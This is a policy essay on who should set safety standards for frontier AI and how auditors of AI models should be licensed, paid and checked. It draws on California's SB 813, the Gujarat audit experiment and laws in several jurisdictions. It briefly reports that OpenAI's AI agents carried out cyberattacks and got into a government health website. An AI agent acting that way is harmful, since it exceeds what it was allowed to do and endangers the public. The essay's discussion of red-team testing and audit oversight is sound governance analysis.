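Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom asked state agencies for stronger proposals. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the measures he asked about came from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. In response, the Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from three professors and a former product leader at Google and Twitter. The report goes much further than SB 813 on who should write the standards. It recommends that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November.

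The report divides the work between the state and the auditors. Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would also refer to national and international standards when writing its own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This resembles a specification whose main text changes less often than its test methods.

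Under the report's plan, if officials ordered a developer to halt a dangerous model, the state's emergency office would then have to investigate and update its safety guidance.

A state standard would be third-party for every developer, because no developer would control the state. Developers could still lobby officials, and a state agency with few specialists might copy what the companies suggested. The governor's summary gives no thresholds or pass marks, so the hardest drafting decisions remain open. If each IVO could set its own pass mark, companies could again look for the easiest one.

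None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign or veto them. Congress could pass a federal law that overrides California's. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill under which a federal centre would write voluntary standards and license IVOs.

### The routes compared

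| | FINRA, the model for Hassabis | SAFA, as reported in September | Open specification | SB 813, as signed | California's November report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | FINRA | Not settled; three developers are planning the body | Anyone can propose text | Each IVO writes its own method | The state writes standards; IVOs write tests |
| Who votes | FINRA's board, then the SEC | Not settled | Usually a technical committee | Nobody votes on a common text | The state, through a process not yet in law |
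| Who pays | Mostly member firms | Probably the industry | Mostly member companies | Companies may pay the IVOs that assess them | Not settled; companies would pay fees to auditors |
| Who can be left out | Firms that FINRA rejects or expels | Probably Meta and many open-model developers at first | In practice, groups without time or staff | Auditors that do not meet the criteria | Auditors without a licence |
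| Who can overrule | The SEC and the courts | No outside body | Depends on the charter | The state can remove an IVO | The legislature, the courts and Congress |
| Third-party? | Largely | Not for its founders | Depends on who approves the text | In form, but developers can choose among methods | Yes, for the state's standards |

More than one body can share this work. A state could decide which outcomes to require and how much risk to accept, since those are public choices, and refer to an open specification for test methods. The SEC and the FASB already share responsibility for American accounting standards in a similar way. The state would still need enough technical staff to notice when a test method had stopped working.

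### The case against a common body

Meta rejects the idea that any one body, public or private, should govern AI safety, and holds that individual companies should be responsible for making their own products safe. There is a reasonable case for this. A company knows its own products, and companies that try different safeguards may discover more than companies that all follow the same specification. Courts can also hold a company responsible without a standards body, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

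This argument works best for ordinary harms, where a company can pay for the damage and improve the product. It is much weaker for a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, because no developer could compensate everyone and the people harmed might never have used its product. A company that expects a catastrophe would bankrupt it also has less reason to pay for precautions against the worst outcomes.

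#### Shutting out competitors

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that the dispute over safety rules is about "who writes them, who gets to participate," and whose interests they protect. He did not object to safety rules as such.

A standard can exclude competitors without naming them if it sets requirements they can't meet. For example, a specification might require developers to screen every request, watch for suspicious users and shut a model down in an emergency. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do all three, but a developer that publishes its model weights cannot, because other people run the copies. California's report has a version of this problem, since it would require developers of large systems to show that they can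 shut their models down.

Drafters can avoid some of these cases by requiring outcomes. An open-model developer might show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, perhaps because the developer removed certain material from the training data. But for some abilities there may be no safe way to release the weights. A strict rule would then be justified, even though closed-model companies would benefit from it. Outsiders will struggle to tell a justified rule from a self-serving one if they cannot see the drafts, the votes and the evidence. SAFA's founders had not said whether they would publish any of these.

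A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt about SAFA. According to 李, this person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution that doesn't solve the problem. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Forum to work on safety and standards. Its reports have been useful, but it has not replaced company-written frameworks.

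#### Competition law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements that keep another company's product off the market. Standards bodies are legal, and courts usually weigh their benefits against their effect on competition. A standards body can still be held liable, as ASME was over its boiler code.

In the early 1970s, a small company, Hydrolevel, sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the dominant manufacturer of such devices was vice-chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) committee that interpreted the relevant part of the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman, who worked for the Hartford boiler insurer, sent a reply that made them sound unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed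 the reply to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name.

SAFA could face similar claims if its founders wrote a rule that open-model developers could not meet. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards bodies with open and balanced procedures have to pay, but it does not protect the companies that take part. Government supervision can provide stronger protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise them. SAFA's founders would therefore lose a likely legal defence, as well as an outside check, if they went ahead without the government. A standard adopted by California would carry less legal risk, because federal antitrust law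 generally does not apply to a state's own regulation.

#### Whether governments know enough

Industry insiders doubt that CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine the newest models, ETV Bharat reports. The California Chamber of Commerce objected more broadly to the commission in SB 813, arguing that no seven people could understand standards and test methods for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists, often over many years.

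The Chamber's argument was probably right about a commission that had to cover all of AI, but it is less convincing against a specification for a few severe risks at a few companies. The small group that wrote the EU Code's safety chapter finished much faster than JTC 21's large committee, though partly because it left the hardest thresholds for developers to set.

The Chamber and three other trade groups had also opposed AB 1405, a companion law that creates a register of AI auditors. They argued that auditors should have clear standards to follow and that the field lacked comprehensive ones. The groups could hold this view and still oppose the commission, since they might prefer an established standards body. But someone has to write the missing standards, and SB 813 as signed leaves most of that work to the auditors.

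### Standards across borders

TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that a California standard would add to a patchwork of state rules. It pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and said that developers could face technically incompatible requirements. This objection is serious for test methods, because a developer might have to run the same evaluation several times with different settings. It is weaker for levels of acceptable risk, because a developer could usually meet the strictest level everywhere.

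In November 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, and the companies also agreed to some independent testing. It was not clear how anyone would enforce these promises.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and the French developer Mistral all signed. Cohere did so about two months after Gomez complained about a cartel, which fits his claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having rules. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Even if the signatories agree on a text, Google and Meta will not have promised to follow it. SAFA, by contrast, has Google's support but no authority over Mistral, Cohere or Meta unless they choose to join.

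## Licensing and paying the auditors

A developer that doesn't control the specification can still look for an auditor who will apply it leniently. Under the invented clause on biological weapons, for example, a developer could pick an auditor that hires attack teams who know only old jailbreaks. All 6,000 attempts might then fail, and the model would meet a strict specification by passing a weak test.

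### How choosing the auditor weakens the audit

If AI developers can choose among several qualified auditors, they have a reason to prefer lenient ones. A developer whose auditor fails a model and delays its release by months can hire a different firm the next year. Other developers who hear about it can ask prospective auditors how they would interpret the specification's difficult clauses. Auditors with a reputation for leniency then win more clients. They can also charge less, because an auditor who expects to pass a model has little reason to pay for thorough testing. Strict auditors lose business or relax their standards. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the same incentives in a market for pollution audits.

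Nobody in this account has to take a bribe. An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient when

q × V > p × L

Here V is the value of the client's future business, and q is how much an honest fail raises the chance of losing it. The chance that someone discovers the auditor's leniency is p, and L is what the auditor would then lose. If V is $4 million and q is 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $2 million on average. If L is $10 million and p is 10 per cent, leniency costs $1 million on average, so the auditor loses less by being lenient.

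A reform can change any of these terms. Having someone other than the developer choose the auditor brings q close to zero, repeating some of the auditor's tests raises p, and the threat of losing a licence raises L.

### Enron and the credit rating agencies

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The risk of losing its business did not keep Andersen honest. After Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, Andersen's other clients left, and the firm stopped auditing in 2002.

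Three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left this out of the reforms that followed. American companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Andersen's fall may also have made the threat of severe punishment less credible. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl, an independent policy analyst, argues that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few remain. He notes that an accounting firm that audited the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined just $745,000. In the example above, a penalty of that size would not deter leniency even if the auditor were certain to be caught.

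Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate their safety. According to Scholl, if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government recognition, but a strict agency would lose market share immediately, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later and would not threaten the firm's survival.

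Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency and found that the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, and the conflict of interest explains only part of the failure because the agencies also relied on poor assumptions about house prices.

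### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm they hire and pay themselves. The state recertifies each audit team every two years, limits it to 15 plants a year, and can ban auditors who file false reports. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even with these rules, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors could hardly have taken all the required samples.

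Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of these in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
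- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

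Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Audits that put airborne particles just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
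| Back-checks that found particles in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors in the old system reported that 93 per cent of plants met the particle limit, although 59 per cent of the back-checks found levels above it. The auditors were evidently inventing readings just under the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it) that would pass without attracting attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

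Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Air pollution did not clearly change. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The researchers attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

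The evidence on honest reporting is much stronger than the evidence on pollution. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in pollution runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. Capping a few extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win business even with back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor cannot do the work if the fee does not cover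 its cost. The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and back-checkers might collude over a longer period.

### What carries over to AI

The finding about firms that worked under both systems matters most for AI. Gujarat already certified its auditors and limited how long they could work for a client, but many still filed false reports when the plants they audited chose and paid them. Licensing competent AI auditors may therefore achieve little if developers can still choose the most lenient ones.

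Back-checks will be harder to do for AI audits than they were in Gujarat, where a second team could take the same kind of sample from the same pipe with the same equipment. A second team auditing an AI model might find a jailbreak that the first missed because the second team was more skilled or luckier, or because the developer had changed the model in the meantime. Back-checks would also cost far more. Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the whole Gujarat reform at around $1,300 per plant, while even a limited AI audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. There are also few audits to check. If frontier developers had 20 audits a year, back-checking 20 per cent would produce four results, too few to tell which auditors were reliable.

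Some parts of an AI audit are easy to repeat. A back-checker could rerun a sample of the recorded prompts on the stored version of the model, grade the answers again, and compare the report with the logs. This would catch an auditor who invented results, as many did in Gujarat, but not one who ran every required test and made little effort to find new attacks.

Planted flaws could test an auditor's effort. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), who proposes changing something at random and seeing whether the person paid to monitor it reports the change. A state agency could have someone weaken one filter in a test copy of a model. An auditor who repeatedly missed such flaws would be either unskilled or not trying. The agency would have to keep the flaw secret from most of the developer's staff, who could otherwise tip off the auditor.

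Random assignment also needs some changes, because AI auditors have to learn how a developer's systems work and the developer has to trust them with its secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A developer could also be allowed to reject an auditor for a specific conflict of interest, such as work for a rival, but not for a reputation for strictness.

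Honest reports improved the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had at least once cut off the utilities of about 10 per cent of the sampled plants. An AI developer will have less reason to respond to an honest audit if it can release its model whatever the result.

### A market of licensed auditors

Another approach lets companies choose their auditors, but the government controls who may offer the service. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones. They also argue that if industry bodies do this instead, private organisations make value choices that should belong to democratic governments.

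In their model, the government sets the outcomes it wants, either as principles or as numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and can switch. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the company and may fine it. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend, restrict or revoke their licences.

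Hadfield and Clark give an example on biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which frontier developers had to hire a licensed company to attack their models to find weaknesses. An expert group would license testing companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks could not get a model to help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The group would decide what counted as high confidence and revise its view as methods improved, perhaps adding exact measures later.

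They hope the prospect of profit would draw investment and skilled people into testing, where they think governments are poor at innovating. One testing company could also hold licences in several countries, even if each required different outcomes, so a developer would not need a separate auditor in each. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their idea. It proposes that private bodies write standards, test models and monitor developers, and that they compete to discover new ways of governing with the help of AI.

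The policy non-profit Fathom introduced its own version in June 2025, with IVOs as the licensed auditors. As Scholl describes it, the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license the IVOs, and could revoke the licence of any IVO that failed to secure those outcomes. Developers would choose whether to take part, and those that did would get some protection from legal liability. An IVO could refuse to certify a developer but, unlike a private regulator under Hadfield and Clark's plan, could not fine it. Scholl points out that an IVO's only meaningful penalty would therefore be to refuse certification, which would cut off its own income.

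Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC (2026) that government oversight is essential because evaluators that depend on large AI companies for revenue could otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom also helped draft the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July 2026.

### Would auditors compete on speed and price?

Scholl thinks the market would reward the wrong things, because once an IVO meets the government's minimum, it attracts clients by working faster and charging less, and "anything else is bad business". Customers might not correct this, since much of the damage from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who never bought it. Someone who buys a building, by contrast, usually wants strict fire rules because they could lose the building. Some customers might even prefer a developer with a light audit, expecting it to spend more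 on features.

Hadfield and Clark agree that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but argue that these regulators would not compete on how well they protect the public, because the government would set that level and a regulator that fell below it could lose its licence. The government would also have to keep enough licensed regulators in the market to make this threat credible, and might limit each one's market share.

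Their answer works well when the government can measure the outcome. If the self-driving cars one regulator oversees have twice as many accidents as another's, officials will probably find out within a year or two. It works much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose the developers that use a lax auditor have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, compared with 0.1 per cent for those that use a strict one. After ten years, the lax auditor would have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the strict one a 99 per cent chance, so officials could learn almost nothing from comparing the two records.

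For these risks, the government has to judge the auditors' methods, as the expert group would in the biological weapons example. But to do that it needs some of the technical knowledge it lacked, which was one reason for using private regulators. This may be manageable, since inspecting audits, as the PCAOB does, takes fewer people than doing them. Still, if the expert group falls behind, companies will be free to choose the cheapest auditor that can satisfy it.

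Scholl adds that assigning auditors at random, one of the remedies discussed for the rating agencies, would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. It would end competition for clients, but auditors could still compete on accuracy. In Gujarat, plants could not choose their auditors, and the most accurate auditors earned more. An AI agency could give more assignments to auditors who found more planted flaws. This would give auditors a reason to invest in better methods, as long as the agency could measure accuracy well.

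### California's register of auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The 2025 version of the bill shows how such a registry could work, though legislators may have changed these details before it became law. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, from January 2027 auditors would have had to enrol with the state and pay a fee before carrying out a "covered audit", an audit that state law required an independent third party to perform. The state would have kept reports submitted through the registry while the auditor was enrolled and for ten years afterwards, and shared them with other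 agencies for enforcement. According to another 2025 analysis, by the California Legislature, auditors would have had to file information including their accreditations, the types of AI they audited, and a description of their procedures detailed enough for a third party to assess their work.

The 2025 definition would have left out many frontier AI audits, because California does not generally require them. An earlier version of the state's law on safety frameworks would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, StateScoop reports.

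A registry makes it easier to see who audits AI systems and to trace complaints. Independence standards can deal with conflicts like Andersen's if they limit what else an auditor may sell to its client. But Gujarat also had certified auditors and rules on independence, and its plants still paid for false reports. If developers continue to choose and pay their auditors, California will also need a way to check the auditors' work.

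### Who should pay

Developers have not settled who should pay auditors, as Anthropic's arrangements show. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays directly for Faculty's evaluations, citing the urgency of the work, while METR and other non-profits planned to use their own funding. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

The table compares five ways to pay for audits. They can be combined, because one organisation can supply the money while another chooses the auditor.

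| Model | Who chooses the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fee | The developer | Quick to arrange | The auditor may fear losing the client |
| Compulsory levy | A public body or an independent board | Developers cannot withhold money after a bad result | Needs a law |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers could set it up without a law | Large contributors may gain influence or leave |
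| Insurer | The insurer, or the developer from an approved list | The insurer loses money if the audit misses a danger it covers | Little reason to care about losses above the policy limit |
| State assignment | A public agency | Developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor | The agency needs expertise and protection from lobbying |

Koivula and Tlaie propose the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they expected this to be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. At the lower end, one company's contribution would pay for at most ten audits at AAL-2. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set entry requirements for auditors, and select and pay them.

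The plan would separate an auditor's income from the approval of any one client, but Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to help start the fund. If contributions were voluntary, a company could leave after an unwelcome audit, and the managers might choose milder auditors to keep the money coming. A compulsory levy avoids this problem. The PCAOB, for example, gets most of its money from fees that listed companies and brokers must pay by law.

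AI insurers could play the role boiler insurers once did. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that pass credible audits, but acknowledge that AI risks are much harder to insure because one failure could cause damage around the world. They also want clear liability laws, since a developer that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to buy insurance.

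The system most like Gujarat's would combine a compulsory levy with state assignment of auditors, an option California's November report also raised. It would have to be more flexible than Gujarat's, since some audits need specialists in biology and others in computer security. The agency could choose at random among the auditors qualified for each task.

No payment model removes every conflict of interest. An auditor may own shares in the developer, especially after working there, or may hope for a job there later. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating auditors after a set period, as UK-listed companies must, and creating a protected channel for auditors to report interference. Staff who have just left a developer may be among the few people who understand its systems, so a ban on hiring them would reduce the supply of auditors.

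### Too few auditors

CNBC reports that METR's website listed fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. In August, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and raised $40 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

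Giving each of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, would take 72 people, more than METR's entire staff. Governments are adding some expertise. For example, the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

Californian legislators originally planned to wait four years before making audits compulsory. In a forum comment, Kodama quotes a committee's explanation that the delay would "give time for the nascent industry of AI auditors to grow". He doubts that the industry needed so long, because Deloitte had already helped Anthropic audit Claude 4 and the other large accounting firms could bring in outside AI experts. These firms could supply people to check records and interview staff. But for the technical work they would need to recruit from METR,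 government institutes or the developers themselves, which compete for the same few specialists.

Compulsory audits would create steady demand, which could attract more people to the work, but if audits became compulsory before enough people had the skills, developers would have to hire whoever was available. A shortage also makes it harder to punish bad auditors. If a state had licensed only three organisations to test for biological risks, revoking one licence could remove a third of its testing capacity. That would give officials a reason to be lenient, much like the one Scholl sees in governments' treatment of the large accounting firms.

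## What would make developers accept an outside specification

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can apply an outside specification only if the developer has agreed to it or the law requires it. Agreement can mean very little, because a developer could endorse a specification and still keep all its own rules. The important question is which takes precedence when the two conflict.

### Beside, beneath or above the company's rules

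Suppose an outside specification allows a persistent user at most a 5 per cent chance of getting past a model's biological safeguards, while the developer's own framework allows 10 per cent. The developer tests a new model and measures 8 per cent.

If the specification only supplements the framework, the developer can release the model under its own figure, though it may have to explain why it prefers that figure. If the specification is a minimum that the framework must meet, the developer has to improve the safeguards before release. It can still promise more than the specification requires, such as a limit of 2 per cent, and its framework still applies to any danger the specification doesn't cover.

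If the specification overrides the framework, the developer has no criteria of its own. The framework becomes a plan for meeting the specification, including the staff, tests and safeguards the developer will use to get below 5 per cent.

| | Beside | Floor | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the company's rule is looser | The company's rule decides | The specification decides | The specification decides |
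| If the company's rule is stricter | The company's rule decides | The company's rule applies as an extra promise | Only the specification counts |
| Purpose of the framework | To set the company's criteria | To add promises and cover other dangers | To plan how to meet the specification |
| What an auditor checks | Whether the company did what it said | The specification, then the extra promises | The specification |

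A shop that takes payment cards is in the third position, because its security policy is mostly a plan for meeting the card brands' standard. Frontier developers are mostly in the first position. A floor would be easier to introduce than an override, because it could cover one danger at first and leave the rest to the companies.

### What the laws bind developers to

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and Australia have each passed or proposed rules for frontier developers. Most of these rules require companies to keep commitments they set for themselves.

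| | What binds the developer | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Who writes the safety criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Its own published framework | Optional | $1 million per violation | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its own published framework | Optional | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The developer |
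| Illinois's SB 315, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Its own published framework | Independent audit every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The developer, unless it opts for a designated federal text |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Duties in the Act, which the Code of Practice spells out | The Commission can test models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Shared between the Code's drafters and the developer |
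| Australia's proposal of November 2026 | A published framework and other duties | Independent evaluation | Not settled | Not settled |

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to write, publish and comply with a framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. *Section 22757.15* sets the penalty for a company that breaks "its own frontier AI framework".

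This is a real change from voluntary promises, and the law also bans materially false statements about compliance. But the company still writes its own framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The developer must describe its approach to incorporating outside standards, so an outside specification would sit alongside the framework, not replace it. The developer can also weaken a threshold, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

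Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* predicts that SB 53 will work as a national standard, because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. That seems right for the duty to have a framework, but it would not make the contents of different companies' frameworks more alike.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the framework and transparency duties in the New York and California laws as identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets developers define their own thresholds. An earlier version required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition, CSIS reports.

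New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, these may include extra reporting and publication requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to report test results in a common form. It probably could not set a capability threshold, because the statute gives that job to the developer.

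#### The missing criteria in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, is the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

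The only standard SB 315 sets for the audit itself is "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover how to plan the work and gather evidence, but not how well a safeguard has to perform. The auditor must turn to the developer's framework for that, because complying with it is one of the duties under audit. The law therefore mandates what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, and a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

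In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley expects that these audits will require developers to show that their safeguards actually work. An ambitious auditor could read "best practices" that way, but the statute does not clearly require it. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor could still fear losing next year's contract.

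A clause in Illinois law could let developers follow a specification written outside the company. The state's emergency management agency is to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are substantially equivalent to the state's requirements and require independent audits. A developer can then choose to follow the federal text. A developer that does so counts as complying with Illinois law to the extent that it meets that text, and violates Illinois law if it violates the text.

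Guidance documents are normally not binding, but Illinois could make a voluntary federal specification enforceable without writing any of it, though only against developers that opted in. No federal text appears to meet Illinois's conditions yet. New York has a similar clause, but it covers only incident reports.

#### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on sale before August 2025.

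The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it has some legal effect. A developer can rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. A developer that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has warned that it may send such developers more requests for information. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

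Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign, and signing does not give them a presumption of conformity. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 and still has to meet the same duties.

Europe has shifted more of the rule-writing from companies to outsiders than any American state has. Outside experts chose the dangers that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess and the evidence they must keep, so those parts are minimum requirements. But each company still sets its own risk tiers, so the Code sets no minimum for the most important number.

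#### Australia's proposal

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate duties for frontier developers and create a regulator to enforce them. The government had just finished reviewing an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties: developers would publish safety frameworks, maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, and respond to updated standards and rules.

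The last duty could take authorship away from the company if a public body writes the standards. Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* quotes the government's July description of its planned AI standards as "clear, consistent and mandatory". But the November announcement did not include a draft bill, a start date or a definition of the companies it would cover. It is too early to tell whether the published frameworks would be plans for meeting the standards or, as in California, the main source of criteria.

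### The legal and commercial levers

A legislature can go further and name an outside standard in a statute. If the statute names one edition, legislators have to pass another law to adopt a newer one, which would be far too slow for tests that may go out of date in months. If the statute names whatever edition is current, a private body can change the law without a legislative vote, and American courts have sometimes refused to allow that. A public agency can solve the problem by approving each edition, as the SEC does with auditing standards.

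A presumption of conformity puts less pressure on developers. They can keep their own rules but must spend time and money proving that those rules satisfy the law. How well this works depends on how strictly the regulator judges those rules. If the AI Office accepted any plausible substitute, following the standard would save a developer very little.

A liability defence helps a developer after something has gone wrong. In an American negligence case, the court decides whether the company took reasonable care, and following common industry practice may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, although few other tug companies supplied them. A developer that relies on its own framework runs the same risk of a court later deciding that it should have done more.

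California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how developers might come to accept an outside specification. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect the public. The court may have to decide which safeguards were necessary without an agreed specification. A developer might prefer to know which safeguards are necessary before it releases a model.

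Legislators would have to decide how strong to make the defence. A complete defence would attract the most developers, but people harmed by a danger the specification missed would get no compensation. A presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut seems better while test methods are immature.

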